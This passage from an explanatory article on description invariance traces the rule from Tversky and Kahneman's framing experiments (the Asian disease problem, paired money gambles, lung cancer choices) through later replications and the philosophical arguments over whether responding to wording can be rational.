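# Description invariance: the rule that preferences should not depend on how options are described

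## What description invariance requires and how people break it

Description invariance is a principle of rational choice that requires two descriptions of the same options to lead to the same preference. For example, a patient who prefers surgery to radiation when a doctor quotes survival rates should still prefer surgery when the doctor quotes death rates. Economists have mostly assumed the principle without stating it, and anyone who infers what people value from their answers to a question relies on it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman produced the best-known evidence that people break it.

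### The Asian disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that an unusual Asian disease threatened to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students chose between a sure programme, under which "200 people will be saved", and a gamble with a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same story but with the results stated as deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the sure programme.

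The two versions describe the same outcomes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and a one-third chance of saving everyone is a one-third chance that nobody dies. The sure programme and the gamble also have the same average result, 200 survivors, so the choice between them depends on attitude to risk. A cautious person can choose the sure programme and a bold person the gamble, but the facts give no one a reason to choose differently in the two versions. Different students answered each version, so the 50-point gap is a difference between groups. Many later experiments have revisited the problem, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* attributes some of the gap to wording that does not match across the two versions.

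A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which researchers usually infer from a choice. A frame is one of several equivalent ways of describing an option. The disease problem, for example, has a gain frame (lives saved) and a loss frame (deaths). A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by changing the frame while the facts stay the same. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) uses the term "risky-choice framing" for wording that presents a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or of losses. Attribute framing, which needs no gamble, describes a single feature of one thing positively or negatively, as when a label describes the same beef as "75% lean" or "25% fat".

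### The rule and its place in decision theory

The rule has a short formal statement. Write P(d) for the probability distribution over outcomes that a description d denotes, and read "d ≽ e" as "the chooser ranks d at least as high as e". Then, for any descriptions d, d′, e and e′:

If P(d) = P(d′) and P(e) = P(e′), then d ≽ e exactly when d′ ≽ e′.

"200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same certain outcome, in which 200 people survive and 400 die. Description invariance therefore requires a person to rank them equally.

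The economist Kenneth Arrow called this property extensionality, a term he borrowed from logic. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) illustrated it with a shopper whose income doubles on the same day as every price. She can afford the same baskets of goods as before, so economists conclude that she will buy the same basket, even though the figures describing her budget have changed.

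Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state the rule in terms of the chooser's own judgement. If a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even when she has not reflected. This version usually agrees with the formal statement, but the two can differ when a chooser sees a difference that the theorist's list of outcomes leaves out, such as that between paying a penalty and missing a bonus of the same size. Some philosophers have since argued that the rule has exceptions.

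The 1986 paper places the rule within expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A person who follows that theory gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this procedure follows from simple conditions on preferences. Tversky and Kahneman singled out four of these conditions as substantive.

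Cancellation requires people to ignore any circumstance in which the options give the same result. Someone who prefers a concert ticket to a book should also prefer "the ticket if it rains tomorrow" to "the book if it rains tomorrow", since without rain she gets nothing either way. Transitivity requires that a person who ranks apples above pears and pears above plums also rank apples above plums. Otherwise a trader could charge her a little for each of a series of swaps that ends with the fruit she started with. Dominance requires people to choose an option over another if it is better in some circumstance and no worse in any other. If two free raffle tickets for the same draw differ only in that one pays $10 more if the winning ball is red, a person should take that one. Invariance requires that preferences not depend on how the options are described, as in Arrow's example of the shopper.

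The order reflects how readily theorists had given up each condition. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had devised choices in which people violate cancellation, apparently for good reasons, and many authors had abandoned that condition. Others had dropped transitivity, because a person who anticipates regret may value an option differently depending on what she turned down to get it. These revisions kept dominance and invariance. Invariance ranked highest because, according to Tversky and Kahneman, everyone accepted it, usually without noticing. A theorist who represents an option as a random variable, for example, has already assumed that two descriptions of that variable count as one option.

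This ranking is evidence of which rules theorists were willing to give up, but it doesn't prove that invariance is binding. It also explains why Tversky and Kahneman thought their experiments were more damaging than Allais's. When people violated cancellation, theorists could weaken the standard of rationality to fit what people did, but few would accept weakening it to allow violations of invariance.

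### What breaking the rule costs

Choosing differently in the two disease problems does not obviously harm anyone, because the programmes have the same average result. A pair of money choices from the 1981 paper supplies the missing cost. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to read two decisions together before answering either:

- Take A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
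- Take C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

Most people played safe with the gains (84% took A) and gambled with the losses (87% took D). Altogether 73% chose the pair A and D, and 3% chose B and C. Adding up each pair gives these totals:

| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 |

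At identical odds, B and C together pay $10 more whether the result is good or bad. When 86 other people chose between the combined options, every one of them took B and C. (The comparison is between distributions. If separate draws settle B and D, a person who holds B and C can still do worse on a particular occasion. Decision theorists call the relation stochastic dominance.)

One argument for invariance rests only on the premise that more money is better than less, rather than on intuition about descriptions. People who choose according to the layout of the page end up with an option that they would reject if they saw the totals. The pattern persisted with real payoffs. In a version with the sums divided by 50, where one participant in ten played for money, 60% still chose A and D.

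Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), showed how general this problem is among people who treat each decision on its own, a habit they call "narrow bracketing". Gamble B is gamble D with $1,000 added to every payoff. A person who picks A gives up B for $240. If she also picks D, she refuses to exchange it for a loss of $750, which is equivalent to refusing $250 for B once $1,000 is added to both options. Reversing both choices would leave her with the same risk and $10 more. Similar choices can be constructed for any narrow bracketer whose discount for risk changes when a fixed sum is added to or subtracted from every payoff, which is true of nearly all the preferences that economists use in their models. In the laboratory, 28% of participants chose A and D with small real stakes, and about 60% did with large hypothetical stakes. Violations fell to between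 0% and 6% when people saw the combined options.

Because the result is general, the mistake is not limited to one set of figures, and people can make it simply by taking decisions one at a time, without any special sensitivity to the words "gain" and "loss". It is a failure of invariance because the two-part page and the table of totals describe the same set of available results, yet people choose differently depending on which one they see.

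The same reasoning applies to the disease problem. Suppose an official faces two separate outbreaks, each threatening 600 people. In the first, where the options are described in terms of lives saved, she prefers saving 199 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the second, where they are described in terms of deaths, she prefers the same gamble to 400 certain deaths. Together, her choices lead to 401 deaths with probability one third and 1,001 with probability two thirds. The opposite choices would lead to 400 or 1,000 deaths with the same probabilities. An official whose framing effect is strong enough to outweigh one life therefore accepts an extra death with no benefit in return.

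### Lung cancer and two-stage games

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) studied a choice that patients face. They asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of every 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 respondents given survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 given mortality figures. Radiation's advantage evidently seemed larger when described as reducing the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than when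 described as raising the chance of immediate survival from 90% to 100%.

The effect was as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among clinic patients. Arrow reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read about survival, compared with 50% when they read about death.

Wording can also change how people treat a probability. In one problem, respondents chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 option. Another group considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. In this version, 74% chose the $30. The two problems offer the same prizes at the same odds, since a 25% chance of reaching the second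 stage gives a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Tversky and Kahneman named this the pseudocertainty effect because the $30 seems certain even though it depends on reaching the second stage.

A version about tumours, given to 72 physicians, produced the same reversal. When the problem first separated treatable tumours from untreatable ones, 68% chose a treatment that offered shorter but "certain" survival, compared with 32% when the problem gave the overall odds.

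### Why the frame changes the choice

Tversky and Kahneman explain these results with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, a person first forms a picture of the options and then evaluates them as pictured. The picture includes a reference point, the level from which she counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Habit, expectation and wording all influence the reference point. The word "saved" can lead a reader to start from 600 deaths and count lives saved as gains, while "will die" can lead her to start from no deaths and count deaths as losses.

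People then evaluate outcomes along an S-shaped curve. Each additional unit gained or lost matters less the further it is from the reference point, so the step from 0 to 200 lives feels larger than the step from 400 to 600. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

A rough calculation shows how the curve reverses the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the curve to choices by 25 graduate students and found a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses. Their choices were about money, so applying the exponent to lives is only an illustration. Let v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(−x) = −(x^0.88) for losses, and use the stated probabilities as they are.

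| Frame | Sure programme | Gamble | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure programme |
| Deaths | −(400^0.88) ≈ −195 | −⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −186 | Gamble |

Loss aversion does not contribute to this reversal. Multiplying the scores for both losses by 2.25, the median estimate from the same students, gives about −439 and −418, so the gamble still scores higher. The bend in the curve causes the reversal, as it does in the money problem, where A scores 124 against 109 for B, and D scores −327 against −339 for C.

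With plain probabilities, the formula cannot explain the pseudocertainty effect, because it scores an 80% chance of $45 above a sure $30 and also scores the $45 option higher in the single-stage problem. Prospect theory therefore replaces each probability with a decision weight. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, but give certainty its full weight. On the 1992 estimates, an 80% chance has a weight of about 0.61, low enough that the sure $30 scores higher. Chances of 25% and 20% have weights of about 0.29 and 0.26, close enough that the larger prize scores higher. In the two-stage game, people ignore the first stage, which is common to both options, and evaluate the second as if they had already reached it.

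Two problems in the 1986 paper isolate the effect of the reference point. In the first, respondents imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. In the second, they imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 64% gambled. Both problems offer a choice between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. Varying people's initial wealth by $200 had little or no effect, so the different starting sums do not explain why most respondents preferred the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

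Loss aversion accounts for cases that involve no gamble. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students whether rich parents should receive a larger tax exemption for their children than poor parents, and they said no. When he described the same tax gap between households with and without children as an extra tax on the childless, they wanted the childless rich to pay a larger extra tax than the childless poor. A tax table can start from either the childless household or the family with children, and the sums due are the same.

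### Two ways to guarantee invariance

Tversky and Kahneman identify two procedures that would guarantee invariance. One is to translate every description into a single standard form, called a canonical representation, before evaluating the options. An investor might restate each choice as a distribution of total wealth, and a health official might restate outcomes as numbers of survivors, even if the report counted deaths. Two versions of the same problem would then be identical when evaluated, so the shape of the value curve couldn't make preferences differ between them. Human vision makes a similar correction automatically, which is why a white plate looks round and white even from an angle in dim light, but people don't automatically correct for how a choice is described.

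It is also not always clear what the standard form should be. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by overall mortality, by deaths from disease or by deaths from the particular disease. People would be consistent if they kept to any one of these, so consistency alone does not determine which to use. The choice matters because a policy whose effect looks large by one measure can look negligible by another.

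One way to satisfy description invariance is to value options in proportion to both probability and amount. Saving 200 people for certain then has the same value as a one-third chance of saving 600, whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. This approach has some appeal for human lives but is hard to accept for money, because it makes an even chance of $2 million as good as a sure $1 million. Outcomes such as pain or dignity may not have an amount to multiply. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

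People do obey the rules of rational choice when they can see that a rule applies. The 1986 paper tests this with two lotteries, in which the colour of a marble determines the prize:

| Lottery | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Better | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

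All 88 respondents chose the better lottery. The experimenters then merged the colours that paid the same amount. The worse lottery became a 6% chance to win $45, a 1% chance to win $30 and a 3% chance to lose $15. The better one became a 7% chance to win $45, a 1% chance to lose $10 and a 2% chance to lose $15. The odds and prizes were the same as before, but people could no longer identify the better lottery by comparing colours, and 58% of 124 people chose the worse one. Prospect theory could originally explain this result. Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory in 1992 so that it always respects stochastic dominance, and they acknowledged that the new version cannot account for such mistakes.

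Economists expected such errors to matter little outside the laboratory because higher stakes would make people think harder, experience would teach them, and those who did not learn would lose out to competitors. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman replied that each of these factual claims needs its own evidence. Incentives increase attention, but attention does not help someone who has no idea that another frame exists. Learning requires prompt and accurate feedback, and managers and politicians seldom find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. Competition among racetrack bettors produces accurate odds on which horse will win, but bettors persistently underrate the favourite's chance of finishing second or third.

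Tversky and Kahneman's central conclusion was that no single theory can describe both how people ought to choose and how they do choose, because the first kind of theory must require invariance and the second must allow for its violation. The inference is valid, so the conclusion depends on two premises, that the violations are widespread and systematic and that the rule has no exceptions. In 1981 they had judged individual choosers less harshly, writing that looking for alternative frames takes effort and that a person who acts on the first one that comes to mind is not necessarily irrational.

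## How well the framing experiments have held up

Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion about theories of choice holds only if people break description invariance widely and systematically. Three findings bear on whether they do. The framing effect recurs reliably when other researchers run the experiment, at about half its original size. It shrinks further, but doesn't disappear, when both versions state every outcome and so give strictly the same information. The people who show the effect disagree about whether they have made an error.

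### Whether the effect recurs

The clearest estimate comes from Many Labs, in which teams around the world tested the same 13 psychological effects with the same online materials. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from 6,344 participants across 36 samples. The teams kept the wording of the disease problem, except that they dropped the word "Asian" and named the country where each team worked.

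Klein and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The original 1981 experiment had a d of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.37), and the pooled replications had a d of 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). A d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 28 percentage points, as when 64% choose the sure programme in one frame and 36% in the other. The gap in the original experiment was 50 points. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and never significant in the opposite direction. It varied between samples no more than expected by chance, and its size was about the same online and in the laboratory, and inside and outside the United States.

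This estimate includes every team's result, so selective publication cannot have inflated it. But all 36 repetitions used the same text, so they share any flaw in it, and most of the samples came from rich Western societies.

Meta-analyses pool experiments, so they cover a wider range of stories, amounts and probabilities, but they have to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Steiger and Kühberger's 2018 meta-analysis put the effect at 0.52 after such a correction, with estimates from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers to the disease problem from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on a closely related scale.

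There is less evidence on attribute framing. Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) pooled 25 studies of how people respond to descriptions of food. Positive descriptions improved attitudes considerably (d = 0.82) but barely changed what people intended to do (d = 0.05). A "75% lean" label may therefore make beef seem better without increasing sales much.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether the framing effect depends on the problem being remote from people's lives. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave 1,000 Americans a modified version of the original problem, with the same odds, in the autumn of 2020. Respondents imagined running pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and chose between two ways of relaxing the rules. The sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular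 when the outcomes were described as lives saved than when they were described as deaths, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of Gaines's data count against one possible reading of this result, that wording stops mattering once a problem feels real. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, and about 14 points among those who were losing sleep over the pandemic, although both groups were too small to support firm conclusions. The gain version also had new wording, offering to save "200 of those 600 people", which made the other 400 easier to notice. Gaines doubts that this explains the result, because answers to the loss version differed most from those of 1981.

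Gaines also compared this result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, and they differed little between questions about COVID-19 and questions about an unnamed disease. A null result from a single modified version shows that the effect can fail to appear, but not which modification was responsible.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. In a 2002 experiment with gambles, Kühberger and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payoffs and small with larger ones. They found the usual framing effect with the larger payoffs, but people tended to gamble in both frames when little money was at stake.

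### Whether it survives strictly equivalent wording

The original problem describes both possible results of the gamble but only half of the sure programme's outcome, either that 200 people will be saved or that 400 will die. The psychologist Anton Kühberger raised this objection in 1995. When he added to the statement about the 200 survivors that the other 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. Several later studies found the same, which suggested that the most famous violation of invariance came from comparing incomplete descriptions.

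*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. Earlier studies had typically given full descriptions to fewer than 100 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* did find an effect with full descriptions, but only 97 people had read them. DeKay repeated that experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom read full descriptions. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often participants chose the gamble under four of the wordings, with examples that use the numbers from the original problem.

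| Wording | Gamble chosen, gain frame | Gamble chosen, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: half of the sure outcome, both parts of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Full: both halves of the sure outcome, both parts of the gamble | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Other half of the sure outcome ("400 will not be saved" or "200 will not die"), both parts of the gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Standard half of the sure outcome, only the "none saved" or "none die" part of the gamble | 11.3% | 82.3% |

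Full descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 points to 10, so the missing information explains more than half of the standard effect. The remaining gap appeared whichever option came first and was statistically significant for three of the four topics. The size of a framing effect also depends heavily on the exact wording. In the last two rows, one combination of incomplete descriptions reverses the effect and another triples it.

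David Mandel raised a different objection in 2014. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved. If readers take it that way, the sure programme is better than the gamble on average, because more than 200 people might live. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure programme is worse on average. Someone who chose the sure programme in the first version and rejected it in the second would then be responding sensibly to two different problems.

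Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap was half as large, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction could easily have been due to chance.

Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each group and reported the results in *Exactly*, a 2013 post on their research blog, Data Colada. The framing effect remained strong with "exactly" in the wording (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, compared with 25% when it was described as letting 400 die. This 38-point gap is larger than the typical gap with the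 ordinary wording.

The "at least" reading therefore cannot be the main cause of the effect. It also does not easily explain why the same pattern appears in choices about money. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) points out that few people would take a sure gain of a stated sum to mean that sum or more. However, adding "exactly" to the sure programme leaves half of its outcome unstated, so this test does not answer Kühberger's objection. DeKay's full descriptions address both the objection and the "at least" reading, since they state that 200 people will live and 400 will die, so "200" cannot mean "at least 200".

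### Which explanation the results favour

Prospect theory attributes the effect to the curved way people value gains and losses. The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed its main rival, fuzzy-trace theory, which attributes the effect to the gist of the options, the simplest summary that distinguishes them. In the gain frame, the sure programme reduces to "some people will be saved" and the gamble to "some people will be saved or nobody will". Saving some is better than saving nobody, so people choose the sure programme. In the loss frame, the comparison is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble.

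In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner tested prospect theory against fuzzy-trace theory by deleting the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies, depending on the framing. Prospect theory gives an outcome of zero no value, so deleting it should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, the framing effect should vanish because the deletion removes the contrast between "some" and "none". Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), with 1,119 Chinese participants who answered four questions about health and the environment. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble.

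| Description of the gamble | Gain frame, 2010 | Loss frame, 2010 | Gain frame, 2021 | Loss frame, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| "None" part removed | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| "All" part removed | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The middle row favours gist over prospect theory, and the two experiments agree, so the result is unlikely to be an accident. The other rows don't distinguish between the theories, because both predict a framing effect with the usual gamble and a large one when only the "none" part remains. One weakness of the test is that a gamble with a part missing is ambiguous. A person who reads only that there is a one-third chance of saving everyone may assume that some people will survive in the remaining cases too.

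Zhou and colleagues ran two further studies, each with about 900 people, and found the same pattern when the gamble's chance of success was 25%, 47% or 72%. It also held when the gamble was about 20% better or worse on average than the sure option, so the effect does not depend on both options having the same average result. With the ordinary wording and the worse gamble, 44% gambled in the gain frame and 70% in the loss frame.

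The effect that remains under full descriptions is harder for both theories to explain. None of the three versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested predicts it, because each frame then contains contrasts that favour both options equally. Prospect theory can allow for it, since "saved" and "die" may still set different reference points, but it does not explain why completing the descriptions should shrink the effect by more than half. The "exactly" result is compatible with both theories, because "exactly 200" has the same value as 200 in prospect theory and still amounts to "some" in fuzzy-trace theory.

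DeKay's preferred model scores each description by how good or bad it sounds. A description scores +1 if it gives only the good part of an option, −1 if only the bad part and 0 if both. People lean towards the option with the higher score. With the standard wording, the sure programme scores +1 in the gain frame and −1 in the loss frame, while the gamble scores 0 in both, so the model predicts the usual framing effect. With full descriptions, every score is 0, so the model predicts no effect.

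DeKay then gave less weight to phrases containing "not". In the best fit, "400 people will not be saved" scored −0.23 instead of −1, and "200 people will not die" scored +0.23 instead of +1. Averaging the two halves of a full description gives the sure programme about +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, so the predicted effect is 39% of the standard one, close to the 42% in the raw percentages. DeKay added this adjustment after planning the study and estimated it from the same choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. But the same scores also fit the data from the 2024 experiment better than the rival models did.

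Wording cannot be the only source of such patterns, because animals show them too. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one or seven food pellets, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Like people, the birds took more risks when the outcomes fell short of what they expected, which fits the idea of a reference point. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) tested four formal models of framing on human choices and found that most people fitted some hybrid of them. The evidence as a whole also suggests that reference points matter, but that much of the effect in the disease problem comes from which parts of an outcome the text mentions.

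### What weakens the effect

Making people deliberate reduces the framing effect to some extent, as Almashat and colleagues (2008) found, for example. Being thoughtful by disposition seems to help less. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023) found no consistent link between people's thinking style and their susceptibility to framing. Skill with numbers also makes little difference in most studies.

Hearing another point of view appears to reduce framing effects more. In experiments the political scientist James Druckman published in 2004, the effects weakened when participants also heard the opposing frame or discussed the problem with people who had read that frame. Attribute framing effects can also fade or disappear when people try a product as well as read about it. Experiments in which participants see a single description and answer alone therefore favour framing effects, although patients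 and shoppers are often in the same situation.

### Whether people regard it as an error

Because of disputes about whether two descriptions are really equivalent, Tversky and Kahneman left that question to the people making the choice. What those people think on reflection is therefore part of the evidence.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote confidently in 1984 that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. These respondents still wanted to play safe when the options were described in terms of lives saved, to gamble when they were described in terms of lives lost, and to be consistent. Kahneman later recalled that public-health officials responded with "embarrassed silence" when told that their own answers were inconsistent. But neither he nor Tversky reported how many people they had asked or what proportion wanted to be consistent.

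In 1993 Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the framing effect whether the two versions of a problem should be treated alike, as description invariance requires. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 69% of those who showed the effect on the disease problem in her first experiment said the versions should be, as did 47% in her second. The other 31% and 53% did not regard their answers as an error.

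In three experiments, McKenzie and colleagues also gave people arguments for and against the rule. They reasoned that if rationality requires invariance, people who understand the rule better should accept it more.

In the first experiment, participants read about a patient deciding whether to have a treatment. Her doctor could describe it as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and a pie chart showed participants that these were the same result. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Reading an argument for invariance, an argument against it, or both made no significant difference to their answers.

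In the second experiment, participants rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once with the label "85% lean" and once with "15% fat". Forty-five percent of them rated the beef differently under the two labels. After the experimenters put the questions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, 15% of participants changed an answer, usually to make the two agree. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two labels, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among those who had done so and 3.3 among the rest. After both groups read the arguments, these averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4, so acceptance of the rule fell slightly.

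These two experiments are weak evidence against invariance itself. A doctor's choice of words can reveal what she thinks of a treatment, and a label can suggest how a product compares with its competitors. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to respond to such clues may still believe that people should respond the same way to two descriptions that contain the same information.

The third experiment used the disease problem, where such a clue is harder to identify. Participants answered both versions in turn. The sure programme was chosen by 71% in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of participants showed a framing effect across their own two answers. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two versions, from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). Those who showed the effect gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. The argument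 against invariance this time was that a problem can have several reasonable perspectives and no single right answer. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much influence.

The 0.1 is the hardest figure for Kahneman and Tversky to explain, because it comes from people who did not show the effect and so had no inconsistency to defend. The 1.3 is easier to discount, since people may call an answer reasonable because they have just given it. The results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question about the arguments, and small changes to the arguments might have changed how much they influenced people.

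People may show more support for the rules of rational choice when asked in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues note that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used a different method and got rather different results. The kind of example may also matter. People who tolerate different answers about an imaginary epidemic might be less willing to tolerate them in the paired money choices, where following the frame leaves them $10 worse off at the same odds.

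## Arguments that responding to the description can be rational

Many people who show a framing effect see nothing unreasonable in it, and several philosophers and psychologists have argued that some of them are right. A framing effect shows only that people choose differently under two descriptions. To conclude that someone has chosen badly, a critic needs four premises:

1. The two descriptions denote the same options.
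2. The chooser can recognise that they do.
3. The speaker's choice of one description over the other tells the chooser nothing relevant to the decision.
4. Rational preferences rank every pair of options.

If all four premises hold, a person who picks one option under the first description and the other under the second has made at least one wrong choice. Her ranking nearly always has one option on top, and because she learns nothing from the wording, that option should be the same both times. Tversky and Kahneman discussed whether descriptions match and whether people would recognise that they do. McKenzie and colleagues argue that critics usually assume the last two premises without stating them.

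Responding to the description can be rational when two options are exactly tied. A person who cares only about the average number of survivors is indifferent between the two programmes in the disease problem, so she can pick either one each time without error. But even the slightest improvement to one option breaks the tie, and Zhou and colleagues found framing effects even when one option was better on average.

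The argument lets an experimenter find fault with a pair of choices without knowing what the person values or which choice was wrong. That makes it powerful, but also entirely dependent on its premises.

### Whether the options are the same and the chooser knows it

In *Description invariance* (2023), the philosopher Sarah Fisher asks what the rule should require of people who don't know everything. She imagines a history student who admires the speeches of Cicero but not those of Tully, unaware that these are two names for one man. The student is missing a fact, but he is not irrational.

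However, not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same thing does not always make it rational to respond to them differently. In another of Fisher's examples, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" than if he called it "the yellow one". She doesn't know that both phrases refer to the same dress, but the brand has no bearing on the fit of a dress she has just worn.

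Fisher therefore allows a person to evaluate one thing differently under two descriptions only if two conditions hold. First, the person must think that the descriptions, as she understands them at the time, might refer to different things or to the same thing in different circumstances. Second, that difference, if real, must justify the different evaluations. The student meets both conditions, but the customer fails the second.

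This version of the rule challenges Tversky and Kahneman's test, which asks whether a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions match. Fisher objects that seeing both descriptions together can change how a person reads each one. Someone told that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" might take this to mean at least 40%, and read the figure as exact only after seeing "missed 60%" beside it. That person's first answer could then have been reasonable, even if they later disown it. Fisher acknowledges that this is speculative. In an earlier article, *Rationalising Framing Effects* (2020), she argued that the "at least" reading excuses a choice only if the words have that meaning in context.

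The best reply is that DeKay still found a framing effect with full descriptions, which are hard to interpret in more than one way. Misunderstanding may excuse part of the ordinary effect, but probably not all of it.

Others deny that the two descriptions mean the same thing. Geurts pointed out in 2011 that "it's good that 200 people will be saved" makes sense, while "it's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous. McKenzie and colleagues reply that it is unclear why a difference in meaning should matter if both phrases give the chooser the same information. For an official choosing a programme, the same number of people survive it whichever sentence she reads.

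A theorist could instead count the outcomes themselves as different, which is sometimes reasonable. A driver who pays a $10 penalty may mind being punished as well as losing the money, while a driver who misses a $10 bonus has not been punished. But without some limit, this move would leave the rule forbidding nothing. If the theorist treats "200 survivors, described as 200 saved" and "200 survivors, described as 400 dead" as two outcomes, then in the formal statement of the rule, P(d) = P(d′) holds only when d and d′ are the same description. The rule would then require only that a person rank each description the same as itself. The same move could leave transitivity forbidding nothing, because "an apple when the alternative is a pear" could count as a different thing from "an apple when the alternative is a plum".

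Fisher's requirement that a difference must justify different evaluations limits when responding to a description is rational, although people can disagree about which differences qualify. Being punished plausibly qualifies, but it is much harder to find a qualifying difference in the disease problem. A reader may feel worse on reading the word "die", but her brief distress is a poor reason to change a policy that affects 600 lives.

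### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two descriptions are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. Speakers seldom choose their words at random, so logically equivalent descriptions are often not information equivalent.

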